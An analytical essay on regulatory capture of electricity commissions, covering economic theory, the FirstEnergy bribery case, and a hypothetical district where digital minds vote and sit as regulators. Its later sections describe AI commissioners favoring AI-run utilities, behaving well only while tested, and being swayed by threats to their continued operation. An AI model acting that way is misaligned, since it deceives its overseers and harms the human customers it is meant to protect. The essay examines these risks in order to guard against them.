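Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the firms it regulates instead of the public. A captured commission keeps all its legal powers but uses them in favor of the utility it regulates. It still holds hearings and audits invoices, and it could order the example district's utility to carry the cooperative's electricity.

One bad decision does not prove capture. Suppose the district's commission approves the $10 million of new wires when software would have relieved the same line for half the cost. The commissioners may have misread the load forecast, had only two engineers to check several thousand pages, or believed that wires are more reliable. Or one of them may be hoping for a job at the utility. The order would look the same in every case, but a bigger budget would help only if the commission was understaffed.

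A series of decisions provides better evidence of capture than a single decision. Ordinary mistakes should sometimes favor customers, though mistakes that come from trusting the utility's own figures will mostly favor the utility. Commissioners who honestly prefer wires to software should still prefer them after a rule change makes software more profitable for the utility.

### Why a commission might favor the utility

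In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for itself and that the regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A government can give an industry money, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes or fix prices. In the 1930s Texas and Louisiana set a 7,000-pound load limit for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroads, but allowed trucks that served only one station to carry 14,000 pounds.

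Firms win such favors because their gains are concentrated while the losses are scattered. If the district's commission allowed one extra cent per kWh, the utility would collect another $10 million a year and each household would pay $100 more. A resident who took a week off work to fight the increase would lose more than that in wages, and neighbors who did nothing would benefit equally if the resident won. The utility could spend several million dollars fighting for the increase and still profit. Voters can't vote on the extra cent separately, either. They choose a governor for many other reasons, and few could name a commissioner.

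The data centers would pay $8 million of that $10 million, so they would fight it. But they might drop their opposition if the utility agreed to collect the money from households instead.

Stigler's account doesn't explain why a captured commission would stop short of the full monopoly price. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, put the theory into mathematical form and showed that political costs limit how much the winning side can take. The regulator in this model wants to stay in office and needs support from both sides. It maximizes

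M(P, π)

where M is political support, P is the price and π is the firm's profit, which itself depends on P. A higher price loses customers' votes, and a higher profit gains the industry's support. The regulator raises the price until the next cent would lose as much support as it gained. Close to the monopoly price, another cent adds almost nothing to profit but still angers customers, so the regulator stops before it gets there.

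As a hypothetical example, let m be the markup, in cents, over the district's 14 cents. Suppose the utility's backing adds 10m to the commission's support and customers' anger subtracts 2.5m², because anger grows faster than the markup. Net support, 10m − 2.5m², is highest when m is 2, so the price would be 16 cents and each household would overpay by $200 a year.

Legislators who disliked this result could replace the commissioners if they knew what was going on. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) models regulators who hide what they learn. The firm knows its true costs, the legislature does not, and the agency sometimes finds out. The agency can conceal its evidence but can't invent any.

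Suppose the district's utility could do its work for $130 million a year instead of $140 million, and the commission's staff discover this. If they report it, rates fall. If they claim to have found nothing, the utility keeps $10 million, and it would give up to that much for their silence. Much of the value would be lost on the way, since bribes are risky and a promise of a future job is worth less than cash. The legislature can prevent the deal by making honesty pay better:

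reward for evidence ≥ share of the payment that reaches the staff × profit the secret protects

If a quarter of the $10 million that concealment is worth to the utility reaches the regulator, the reward for disclosure has to be worth $2.5 million. The legislature could also make concealment less valuable by requiring the utility to return half its gains to customers. Concealment would then be worth $5 million, and a reward of $1.25 million would be enough. Laffont and Tirole concluded that the threat of capture pushes governments toward weaker incentives for firms to cut costs. A price cap strengthens those incentives, which makes the regulator's silence more valuable to the utility.

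Their model assumes that the agency can uncover information about the utility. If nobody but the supplier's AI understood the network, the agency's staff would have no secret to sell, and the utility would keep the $10 million without paying anyone.

### Whether regulation lowered prices

Stigler's doubts about regulation began with electricity. In *What Can Regulators Regulate?* (1962), he and Claire Friedland compared electricity prices from 1912 to 1937 in American states with and without a regulatory commission, adjusting for factors such as fuel costs, hydroelectric power, income and city size. They found no evidence that regulation had lowered prices for consumers (ProMarket, 2022).

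The comparison had weaknesses. Cities in states without a commission still limited rates through the utilities' franchises, so the study mostly compared two kinds of regulation. States that created commissions early may also have differed from the rest beforehand. In 1978, Gregg Jarrell found that the early states had started with lower prices and profits, and that both rose after regulation began. His result fits Stigler's theory better than Stigler's own result did. But Christopher Knittel reported in 2006 that states were more likely to adopt regulation where generating capacity was short and few homes had electricity, which suggests that legislators also had consumers in mind.

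These studies are of little use in judging a price of 40 cents, because they cover a period when customers had leverage that the district's households lack. Before the Second World War, many factories ran their own generators and households could manage without much electricity, so even an unregulated utility had to be careful about its prices.

Later research has mostly compared commissions with one another. About ten American states elect their commissioners, and in most of the others the governor appoints them. In *Elected versus Appointed Regulators*, Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate (2003) argued that this difference should affect electricity rates. When a governor appoints the commission, rates are one issue among dozens and few people will change their vote over them, so the governor can please the utility without losing many votes. In an election for the commission itself, rates are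 the only issue. Using several decades of prices from many states, they found that households paid less where voters chose the commissioners.

Lower prices do not always benefit customers, because elected commissioners may underfund the network to win the next election. Formby, Mishra and Thistle found in 1995 that utilities in states with elected commissioners had lower bond ratings. Lower ratings make borrowing more expensive, and customers eventually pay the interest.

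Job security may also matter. Clare Leaver (2009) argued that some officials avoid decisions that would make an interest group complain, because complaints draw attention to mistakes. In her data on American commissions, longer terms of office were associated with more rate reviews and lower household bills.

### FirstEnergy and the commission's chairman

The best-documented recent case of capture involves FirstEnergy, which owns three electric utilities in Ohio. Most of the account below comes from the company's admissions in its *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) with the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio.

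Sam Randazzo was a lawyer for a group of large industrial customers, which had good reason to resist FirstEnergy's price increases. He was also a paid consultant to FirstEnergy. In 2015 the company agreed to raise his fees, and in exchange his group withdrew its opposition to a rate plan.

On December 17, 2018, Randazzo forwarded FirstEnergy executives a notice that the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) was looking for a commissioner. Two of them visited him at home the next day. On December 19, he texted them a list of the consulting payments he expected through 2024, totaling $4,333,333. FirstEnergy wired him the whole sum on January 2, 2019, although it had no legal obligation to pay then. His selection as chairman became public on February 4. The company admitted that it paid him so that he would act in its interest as chairman.

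FirstEnergy wanted to avoid a rate case due in 2024, which executives called the "Ohio 2024 hole" and expected to hurt the share price. In November 2019, an order from the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) eliminated the requirement to file it. In *Grand jury indicts former state public utilities chairman for federal bribery*, federal prosecutors alleged that Sam Randazzo, then PUCO's chairman, had put the language that did this into the order. They also quoted an executive's message from March 2020 about gossip at the commission over whether Randazzo worked "there or for us".

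The company also bought help in the legislature, sending about $60 million to benefit Larry Householder, the speaker of the Ohio House, through nonprofit groups that do not have to name their donors. On July 23, 2019, the legislature passed House Bill 6. It included a $1.3 billion bailout of two nuclear plants, according to States Newsroom's *Utility executives reindicted on state bribery charges* (2026), and a provision that protected FirstEnergy's revenue when sales fell. The nuclear charge on an ordinary household would have been 85 cents a month, an example of Stigler's scattered losses. Opponents nevertheless tried to force a referendum. FirstEnergy paid $13 million of the $60 million that October to help defeat them, and they failed to collect enough signatures in time.

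Federal agents arrested Householder in July 2020. The next year the legislature repealed the nuclear bailout before customers had paid for it, though subsidies for two old coal plants lasted until 2025.

A federal jury convicted Householder of racketeering in 2023, and he is serving 20 years. The U.S. Supreme Court let the conviction stand in April 2026. Randazzo denied the charges against him and died by suicide in April 2024, before either his state or his federal case came to trial.

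The state tried FirstEnergy's former chief executive, Chuck Jones, and its former top lobbyist, Michael Dowling, in Akron in early 2026. The two men said they had meant the $4.3 million for Randazzo's clients and that he had stolen it. Another main dispute was whether Randazzo counted as a public official when the money arrived, according to ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026). The judge excluded evidence of Householder's conviction and of PUCO's own findings against the company. The jury deadlocked at the end of March, and its forewoman put the split at roughly ten to two for conviction, according to Signal Statewide's *FirstEnergy Ohio bribery case ends in mistrial* (2026).

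A grand jury reindicted both men on a combined 22 counts in June. They deny wrongdoing. In July the state's new attorney general expected the retrial to begin in the fall, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *FirstEnergy Corruption Case Heads Back to Trial* (2026). As of June, separate federal charges against them had no trial date.

FirstEnergy paid a federal penalty of $230 million and settled with securities regulators for another $100 million. In November 2025, PUCO (2025), under different leadership, ordered FirstEnergy's utilities to pay $250.7 million. The largest part was three times the $60 million the company had spent on House Bill 6. The penalties totaled more than $500 million, less than half of what the bailout was worth. Without the repeal, they might not have deterred other companies from doing the same.

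### How often capture is proved

The Ohio case is unusual because the company confessed. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, argues that scholars and journalists allege capture far more often than they demonstrate it. It would require anyone alleging capture to explain what the public interest required, and to give evidence that policy moved away from it toward what the industry wanted and that the industry intended that change and plausibly caused it. Posner's *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974) called the economists' version of capture the most promising theory available but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research behind it.

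Most of the evidence that American commissions are captured also fits other explanations. Allowed returns above the cost of capital, for example, could result from capture, but also from slow adjustment to falling interest rates or from commissioners' sincere worries about blackouts. Claire Lim and Ali Yurukoglu (2018) found that states with more conservative politics allowed utilities higher returns, but voters in those states may simply have elected people who think investors deserve more.

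The requirement to prove intent is hard to meet, however. Prosecutors could prove FirstEnergy's intent because its executives texted one another about it. A commissioner who is lenient with a utility for years and then joins its board may have left no evidence of a bargain, or may never have made one.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off without regulation, from weak capture, in which regulation still helps but less than it should. Deregulation, which Stigler's followers often favored as a response to capture, would be a mistake in the example district. A commission that allowed 16 cents would cost each household $200 a year, but abolishing the commission could cost another $2,400.

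### When most of the voters are digital minds

In Peltzman's model, the regulator seeks votes, so its decisions depend on who the voters are and what they buy. Suppose the district has 40,000 human voters, two in each household, and 160,000 digital minds that live in the data centers, pay for their own power and can vote. Humans then have a fifth of the votes and use a fifth of the electricity.

| Decision | Each human voter | Each digital voter |
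|---|---|---|
| Utility overcharges everyone by 1 cent per kWh | loses $50 a year | loses $50 a year |
| Commission divides network costs by peak use instead of energy use | loses $200 | gains $50 |
| Food warehouse raises grocery bills by 10%, and all voters share the profit equally | loses $240 | gains $60 |

Digital minds need electricity as much as humans do, so they would oppose an overcharge that applied to every customer. They might be better allies for human customers than other humans are. A digital mind that read every page of a rate filing and challenged inflated expenses would protect human customers too, at no cost to them.

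Customers disagree over how to divide the electricity bill. The change to peak shares moves $8 million a year from humans to digital minds. If each dollar moved the same number of votes in both groups, the commission would gain no support. If people react more strongly to large losses, as in the markup example, it would lose support, because each human loses four times what each digital mind gains. Being a minority can therefore help a group politically. American farmers, a small share of the electorate, have won price supports since the time of the Nebbia milk case.

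But farmers organize well, and the digital minds could have that advantage here. They might study the proposal and agree on a position in minutes, which would make even $50 worth the effort. Many humans would notice a higher bill but not connect it to a formula for dividing network costs.

Digital minds do not eat, so only humans have a consumer's interest in food. Digital minds also need little drinking-quality water, since data centers can cool their equipment with non-potable water. The last row of the table assumes that the state taxes the warehouse's profit and pays it out equally. Without that payment, digital voters would have no direct stake, but they would also have no reason to defend human shoppers if the warehouse offered digital voters some other benefit.

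Peltzman's limit on prices could fail in a district with digital voters. In his model, the regulator keeps the price below the monopoly level because raising it the last few cents would lose votes. But once every human votes against the commission, further increases lose no more votes, and a commission with solid support from digital voters could survive without a single human vote. In an all-human district, no commission could survive losing every customer's vote.

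Digital voters may not form a bloc. If they split evenly over some other question, 40,000 humans who voted together could decide the election and demand cheap food in return, though the bargain would last only as long as the split.

### Defenses that depend on who votes

A consumer advocate partly solves Stigler's problem of scattered losses by acting for every customer at once. Ohio's advocate, the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, spent six years on the FirstEnergy case. It recommended $544 million in penalties, according to its *OCC’s Five-Year Fight Pays Off*, more than twice what PUCO ordered. It then helped negotiate a January 2026 settlement that returns about $280 million to consumers (*OCC Settlement Secures $280 million in Restitution for FirstEnergy Consumers*, 2026). But the Counsel had not stopped the scheme, and legislatures control such offices' budgets. An advocate for the district's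 humans would be safer if a fixed fee on every bill funded it and the law required it to represent only households, because an office that represented all customers would spend most of its time on digital ones.

Open records help when they cover the payments that matter. FirstEnergy used nonprofit groups because the law let them hide their donors, and PUCO later penalized its utilities $18.9 million for failing to disclose, in a 2015 case, a side deal with Randazzo's industrial group. A useful rule would require a utility to publish every payment to anyone who appears before the commission or might join it. Disclosure also depends on people who can punish what it reveals, so it might change nothing if most voters benefited from the arrangement.

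Courts depend less on votes, and federal prosecutors acted when Ohio's own institutions had not. But criminal trials are a slow and uncertain remedy. In Akron, two holdouts on a jury of twelve prevented a verdict seven years after the payment, in a trial where about 20 defense lawyers faced three for the state on most days. Criminal law also reaches regulatory capture mostly when it involves bribes, and a commission that favored digital customers because they outnumbered humans would not be breaking a bribery law.

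Elections can correct a commission that has ignored its customers. In November 2025 Georgia's voters, angry about rising power bills, replaced two commissioners by wide margins. But utilities can influence these elections too. The parent of Arizona's largest electric company acknowledged in 2019 that it had put more than $10 million into the 2014 races, which included seats on the commission that set its rates. A change in the electorate would also weaken elections more than any of the other usual defenses. By Besley and Coate's reasoning, an elected commission favors the customers who vote, so in the example district it would favor the digital minds on food and perhaps on network costs. Humans might do better if the commission were appointed by a governor who needed their votes on other issues.

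Public or cooperative ownership removes the shareholders who gain from high prices, but the utility can still make bad decisions. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, spent billions of dollars on two nuclear reactors that it and a private partner abandoned in 2017, and it had no shareholders to absorb any of the loss. This kind of ownership also doesn't settle who controls the utility. At the Salt River Project, a public power utility in Arizona, landowners elect most of the board with votes in proportion to their acreage. If the district's utility gave its customers votes in proportion to the power they bought, the data centers would have 80% of the votes. Digital minds would also have 80% if the utility admitted them as members and gave each member one vote.

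The human households could instead form a cooperative that owned only the local wires and the district's food warehouse, with membership tied to a home there. Any overcharge would then return to the people who paid it, and they would not have to trust a commission to regulate those prices. The cooperative would still have to buy its power from the utility and its food from farms. A legislature elected mostly by digital minds could also rewrite its charter, unless its membership rule were protected by a constitution that such a majority could not easily amend.

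## Regulators that are digital minds

Digital minds could sit on the commission as well as vote for the officials who appoint it. AI could also influence the commission without holding a seat. Human commissioners may use AI tools, for instance to search a 10,000-page record, and still reach their own conclusions, or they may keep the legal power to decide but approve whatever an AI system recommends.

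### AI in commissions and governments today

American commissions use AI as a tool. The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* lets commissioners and staff supplement their work with AI, but AI "may not replace individual judgment or analysis". Anyone who uses AI to prepare a filing must make a good-faith effort to check the filing's facts and legal claims, and should say which parts AI wrote.

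Regulators' training in AI is still fairly basic. In April 2026 the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners (NARUC) scheduled three afternoons of online classes on AI for commissioners and their staff, including how to judge utilities' AI proposals in rate cases. According to NARUC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Regulation* (2026), the lead instructor was Andrew Giles Fay, a former chairman of Florida's commission. NARUC's *Artificial Intelligence for Regulators*, an undated slide deck with Fay's contact details, demonstrates ChatGPT by having it rank state commissions on their ethics rules, and says that citations will remain essential.

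It is hard to tell when officials have gone from using AI to following it. In October 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, cited Google's Gemini to defend having the heads of two law-enforcement agencies attend cabinet meetings. Opposition politicians published Gemini answers that they said supported their own side. Lee said he had used Gemini to check legal facts, not to decide how to govern (Yi 2026, *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*). A Korean journalist asked the AI researcher Joanna Bryson how to tell whether a president in that position was still in control. Bryson replied, "There's no simple way to surveil for good use" (Bryson 2026, *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*). She thought powerful people need a network around them that holds them to account.

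American law forbids regulators from signing a rate order without considering the case, but the rule is hard to enforce. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), firms at the Kansas City stockyards alleged that the Secretary of Agriculture had set their rates without hearing or reading the evidence. The Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", though assistants could sift the evidence first. When the case returned in 1941, the Court said that the Secretary should not have been questioned about how he reached his decision. A household that suspected commissioners of copying an AI's recommendation would therefore have a good legal argument but little chance of proving that the copying took place.

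A commission could test whether its members study the AI's recommendations by occasionally planting an error in them. Commissioners might approve 200 sound recommendations with or without studying each one, but also approving ten planted errors would show that they had not studied them all.

No government appears to have given an AI system an office with legal powers of its own. Albania has come closest. Its information-society agency built a chatbot called Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and the government then raised it to ministerial rank (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*). Diella's job was to fight corruption in public procurement. Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of two September 2025 presidential decrees that concerned the appointment.

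Albania's Constitutional Court rejected the opposition's request on October 8, 2026, leaving the decrees in force, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). But the decision gave Diella no authority. The court held that using a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, according to the full text in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026). Whatever the decrees called Diella, the judges found no actual constitutional officeholder whose appointment they could review. JavaNews.al's *Më pak burokraci* (2026) still used the title "virtual minister" on November 17, when it reported that Diella had presented a new system of centralized procurement in a video message.

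The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that an AI system would become an advisory member of its cabinet and of the boards of government companies. An advisory member has no vote, so its influence would depend on how often the human members disagreed with it.

### Four reasons to favor a digital supplier

A digital commissioner might be lenient with the example district's AI-run utility for any of four reasons, each with a different remedy: the two may run the same model, they may depend on the same company, digital minds may share interests, or training may have biased the commissioner toward AI.

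If the commissioner and the utility run the same model, the commissioner can favor the utility without meaning to. A utility's AI that overlooked a cheap alternative to new wires would probably have its oversight repeated by a copy at the commission. Let p be the chance that each AI misses a given mistake, and let ρ measure how closely their failures coincide, from 0 for independent failures to 1 for identical ones. The chance that both miss it is:

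p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

If p is 10%, a commission whose errors are independent of the supplier's lets 1% of such mistakes through, and one whose errors are identical lets through 10%. At a ρ of 0.5, 5.5% get through. The commission can reduce this risk by using a different model, preferably from another developer, and by having human engineers check a sample of its work. A different model helps only as far as it lowers ρ, and models trained on much the same text may miss many of the same mistakes.

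Dependence on the same company could give that company control over the commissioner. The owner of the commissioner's model could retrain it, and the supplier of its computing power could switch it off. If the district's data centers hosted the commissioner, their owners would have a large stake in its decisions, because dividing network costs by peak use would save them $8 million a year. A different model on the same machines would face the same risk. The commissioner would need a host with no interest in the district's rates, a contract that the host could not cancel during a case, and a copy of itself stored elsewhere.

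The agency that builds and maintains a public AI system could also be well placed to tamper with it. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that prosecutors were investigating the agency that developed Diella over alleged bid-rigging. The allegations don't show that anyone tampered with the software.

A digital commissioner could share interests with other digital minds whatever model or host it ran on. Digital minds want low rates, as human customers do, so these shared interests would matter mostly in decisions where the two groups' interests conflict, such as who pays for the network or who loses power first in a shortage. A digital commissioner might also hesitate to put humans in charge of a failing AI-run utility, because the precedent could threaten other digital minds. The district could let digital commissioners set the total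 revenue requirement and let only human commissioners decide matters on which the two groups' interests conflict. Some decisions would be hard to classify. For example, choosing between a new substation for data centers and new wires for houses would affect both the total revenue requirement and how it is divided among customers.

An AI can have a learned bias without having interests of its own, so the bias could affect a tool that summarizes filings for human commissioners as easily as a digital mind with a vote. The remedy is to test for the bias, then retrain the model or hide whatever triggers it. Learned bias is also the only one of the reasons that researchers have studied at length.

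### Experiments on whether AI favors AI

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether language models prefer items that a language model has described. They collected human-written texts about 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each wrote a competing text for every item. For the products, the models worked from a list of features, so they never saw the human seller's prose. The same five models then chose which product or film to recommend buying, or which paper to include in a literature review. The researchers showed each pair of texts in both orders.

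Models might choose machine-written text because it is better. To allow for this, the researchers had people make the same choices without knowing which text was machine-written.

| Item | Models choosing GPT-4's text | People choosing GPT-4's text | Models choosing GPT-3.5's text | People choosing GPT-3.5's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Paper abstracts | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
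| Film summaries | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The gap is very large for products, smaller for papers and absent for GPT-3.5's film summaries. The human figures are rough because only 13 research assistants took part, six for each kind of item. Some models also tended to pick whichever text came first, as Llama 3.1 did for 73% of the products. Showing the texts in both orders keeps this bias from favoring either writer, but it pulls the result toward 50%, which may hide part of a model's preference.

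The models in the experiment were never told who had written anything. In a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) argued that the preference may therefore come from a liking for a certain style rather than from recognizing a fellow AI.

A reanalysis supports that reading. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, took the same data, 21,828 valid choices, and asked whether models favored their own writing over other models' writing. The analysis splits the share of choices that a machine-written text wins into parts:

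share = average + writer effect + chooser effect + γ

The writer effect measures how attractive a model's texts are to every chooser, and the chooser effect measures how much a model favors machine-written text in general. The last term, γ, is the premium that applies only when a model judges its own text, and it came to 1.9 percentage points. Żatuchin then shuffled the choosers' names in all 120 possible ways, and 17 arrangements gave a premium at least as large, so chance could easily explain it. A premium of 5 points would almost certainly have shown up in the data, but the data can't rule out one below about 4.

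This result covers five models, all released by 2024. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question is relevant to its business. The paper also lists studies from 2026 in which models rated others from their own family 3 to 12 points higher. This effect could be neither confirmed nor ruled out from Laurito and colleagues' data.

An older experiment in the same paper may be closer to what would happen if a commission and a utility ran the same model. Four models answered questions after reading one passage from a search and one that a model had written. Żatuchin found an advantage of about 15 points for a model's own passage. But a passage written by a model restates what that model already believes, so the experiment can't show whether the model favored the passage because it wrote it or because it agreed with it. The distinction would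 hardly matter in a rate case, because a commission whose model shared the utility model's beliefs about future demand would find the utility's forecast convincing whether or not its model also favored its own text.

Bias can also affect numerical estimates. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested 11 models, several of them released in 2026. When asked for five recommendations on investments, studies, careers or startups, the models included AI in 75% of their lists and usually put it first. That isn't necessarily bias, since AI may be a good investment. The models were therefore also asked to estimate salaries for 1,002 AI jobs and 1,002 other jobs matched by occupation, state, industry and wage level. Their estimates were 11% too high for the AI jobs and 3.5% too high for the others. Replacing a non-AI job's title with that of its matched AI job,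 while keeping every other detail the same, raised the estimate by about 10%, though recorded pay for the AI jobs was only 2.7% higher.

The recorded pay was a "prevailing wage", a standard figure that employers report when they sponsor foreign workers. AI specialists may earn more than that, in which case some of the apparent bias was accurate. In a third test, which avoids this problem, the models estimated how many degrees and certificates college programs had awarded. Relative to the true numbers, their estimates were about 28% higher for AI programs than for similar computing programs. All 11 models erred in the same direction in both tests, so a commission could not escape this bias just by changing vendors.

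The evidence that points the other way comes from a study of literary style. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) used the French writer Raymond Queneau's retellings of one dull story in dozens of styles. GPT-4 wrote a rival version for 30 of those styles, and thirteen models and 556 people judged which passage fitted the style better. Some saw the passages without author labels, others saw correct labels, and the rest saw the labels swapped.

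| Share choosing GPT-4's version | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 49.4% | 55.3% |
| Correctly labeled as AI-written | 29.8% | 47.8% |
| Wrongly labeled as human-written | 64.1% | 61.5% |

Authorship labels shifted the models' judgments by 34.3 points and people's by 13.7. In a second study, 14 models judged stories written by all 14, and the effect was 25.8 points. Plain labels such as "AI-authored" produced the same pattern as labels naming Queneau and GPT-4. The paper suggests that the models absorbed a human prejudice against machine creativity. People may hold that prejudice about novels but not about engineering reports, so the effect could be much weaker when a model judges a utility's filing.

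### From film summaries to rate cases

None of these experiments had a model decide a rate case or told a model that one company was run by AI and another by humans, so they can't show whether a digital commissioner would allow an AI-run utility a higher return. They do suggest that bias is most likely in judgments that are hard to check. Żatuchin cites a study in which models favored their own text when the prompts concerned style but not when they concerned facts. An AI that compares invoices with market prices is probably safer than one that weighs two experts' testimony on the return on equity.

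If the commission's AI favored machine-written prose, neither the utility nor the consumer advocate would gain an edge, because both would have AI write their testimony. Residents who wrote to the commission themselves would be at a disadvantage. A retired teacher's letter about weekly power cuts might carry less weight than a polished statement containing less information.

Judging by Haverals and Martin's results, an AI that read filings under disclosure rules like Minnesota's might mark down a resident who admitted using a chatbot and trust a company that concealed it. Staff could keep the disclosures in the public record but remove them from the AI's copy, and put all filings into one standard format. They could also have the AI read each case twice, once with the utility's evidence first and once with its opponents' first.

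Overestimating AI in a demand forecast could be expensive. Suppose growth at the district's data centers requires $100 million of new plant. If the commission's forecast were 28% too high and it approved an extra $28 million, the return and depreciation on that extra plant would cost each household about $34 a year. The 28% figure comes from college programs and may be quite wrong for electricity. Human forecasters have made larger mistakes. AEP Ohio, for example, once forecast more than twice as much data-center demand as it later expected.

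### The case for digital regulators

A digital regulator could check every cost entry. In the earlier example, catching padded invoices would save only about $24 a household, but the same capacity would let the commission test the utility's plans against thousands of alternatives. Data is part of the current obstacle. According to NARUC, Kelly Monaghan, a senior official at Pennsylvania's commission, is working on standard formats for utilities' financial and operating records so that AI can do analysis that is "currently impractical or impossible".

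A digital commissioner also needs no job in the industry after leaving office. If the utility could pass the regulator only a twentieth of its $10 million gain from concealment, instead of a quarter, the reward needed to persuade the regulator to disclose would fall from $2.5 million to $500,000. This advantage disappears if the digital mind wants something else the utility can supply, such as computing time or a guarantee that its copies will keep running. Ethics rules would have to ban those gifts as they now ban cash.

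The strongest argument is that the public can test a digital candidate before appointing it. Nobody can give a human commissioner the same rate case twice and expect the second answer to be independent of the first. A digital candidate could decide a case involving a human-run utility, return to its earlier state, and decide an identical case in which AI runs the utility. The number of paired cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting a bias, at the usual 5% level of significance, is roughly:

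n = 7.84 × (σ/δ)²

Here δ is the size of the bias and σ is the standard deviation of the differences between paired decisions. If σ were half a percentage point of return on equity, 196 pairs would be enough to detect a bias of a tenth of a point. A bias of that size would cost each household in the district $2 a year. The testers would need invented cases, because a candidate might remember the outcomes of real ones.

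Testing could continue after a digital commissioner's appointment. A court can't question human officials about how they reached a decision, but it could order a rerun of the digital commissioner's decision with one fact changed. The result would help show whether that fact affected the decision, even if the commissioner's stated reasons were false.

A candidate that recognized the test might behave well only until it took office. Testers could make the invented cases as realistic as possible and slip some into the commissioner's ordinary work, but they could never be sure it hadn't noticed. They would also find only the biases they had thought to look for.

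The ability to copy a digital mind also helps the utility. If the utility ran the same model as the commissioner, it could rehearse a filing thousands of times and submit the version that did best. If the wording of the testimony typically shifted the return on equity by 0.2 percentage points in either direction, the best of 1,000 drafts would gain about 0.65 points, or $13 a year from each household. If every state used the same digital commissioner, one persuasive argument could work in all of them. Keeping the model secret would make rehearsal harder but also stop the consumer advocate from testing it. Letting both sides rehearse might be fairer, if the advocate could afford as much computing power as the utility.

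### What the law says about interested regulators

American law has often dealt with regulators who belong to the group they regulate. Its rules focus mostly on whether those regulators stand to gain from a decision, and much less on what they have in common with the parties.

*Tumey v. Ohio* (1927) concerned the mayor of a village near Cincinnati who tried Ed Tumey for possessing liquor during Prohibition and fined him $100. The mayor received $12 in costs for convicting Tumey and would have received nothing for acquitting him. He made about $100 a month from such fees, and the village kept part of the fines. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the mayor had a "direct, personal, substantial, pecuniary interest" in it. Chief Justice Taft, who had written *Wolff* four years earlier, added that it was generally for the legislature to decide whether kinship, personal bias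 or a remote interest should disqualify a judge.

In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), Alabama's optometry board had brought charges of unprofessional conduct against optometrists who worked for a chain of shops. Only independent optometrists could belong to the board, and almost half of the state's optometrists worked for companies. If the board revoked the licenses of those who worked for companies, its members, as competitors, could expect to gain many of their customers. The Supreme Court agreed that this possible gain disqualified the board from hearing the charges.

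Membership in a rival group did not by itself disqualify regulators in *Friedman v. Rogers* (1979). The Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that reserved a majority of seats on the state's optometry board for members of a professional association that excluded most optometrists with commercial practices. A commercial optometrist had no constitutional right to a sympathetic board, though he was entitled to an impartial hearing if the board brought charges against him. By that reasoning, a legislature could probably give digital minds most of the seats on a utility commission without violating households' due process rights.

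A later case, *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), concerned antitrust law. Six of the board's eight members were practicing dentists elected by other dentists, and most of the members had earned substantial fees from whitening teeth. When people without dental licenses began offering whitening at low prices, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering them and others in the business to stop. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a board controlled by active participants in the market it regulates is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto them, and not take part in the market itself. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, complained that the majority had not said how many members amount to control or who counts as an active participant.

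A digital commissioner who sold electricity in the district, or managed a company that did, would clearly be an active participant, but one who merely resembled the AI running the utility would not. If every commissioner merely resembled that AI, the state could probably leave them unsupervised without exposing their orders to antitrust suits.

Of the four reasons for favoritism, these cases most easily cover dependence on a common owner, but only if the commissioner stands to gain or lose by the decision. The threat of being switched off for ruling against its host would tempt a commissioner more than the $12 in costs in *Tumey*, although no court has decided whether continued operation counts as a pecuniary interest. Running the same model gives the commissioner nothing to gain, so *Tumey* would not apply. It would not normally cover a learned bias either, unless a party could prove that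 the commissioner had prejudged the case.

Interests that a commissioner shares with many others are harder to judge. A digital commissioner who lived in the district's data centers and paid for power there would gain $50 a year if the commission allocated network costs according to peak use. That is more than the mayor earned from convicting Tumey, but 160,000 other digital minds would gain the same amount. Courts usually tolerate interests that an official shares with the public. In 1976 a federal appeals court let a judge hear a power company's lawsuit even though he was its customer and might receive a small refund. A human commissioner would lose $200 from the same decision on network costs, so a rule that disqualified the digital commissioner would disqualify the human too.

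Judges have likewise refused to treat a judge's group identity as a stake in the case. In 1975 a law firm accused of discriminating against women asked Judge Constance Baker Motley to step aside, partly because she was a woman. She declined, noting that every judge has a sex and a race, so the firm's argument would disqualify all of them. The comparison with digital minds is imperfect because they can be copies of each other, and two copies might each treat the other's gain as its own. American law has no category for this kind of interest.

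A state legislature could bar a digital commissioner from any case in which the supplier runs a copy of the same model or another version trained from it. Federal law already requires judges to step aside when a close relative is a party, and it defines closeness by degrees of relationship. Taft's opinion would not prevent such a rule, because it left kinship to the legislature.

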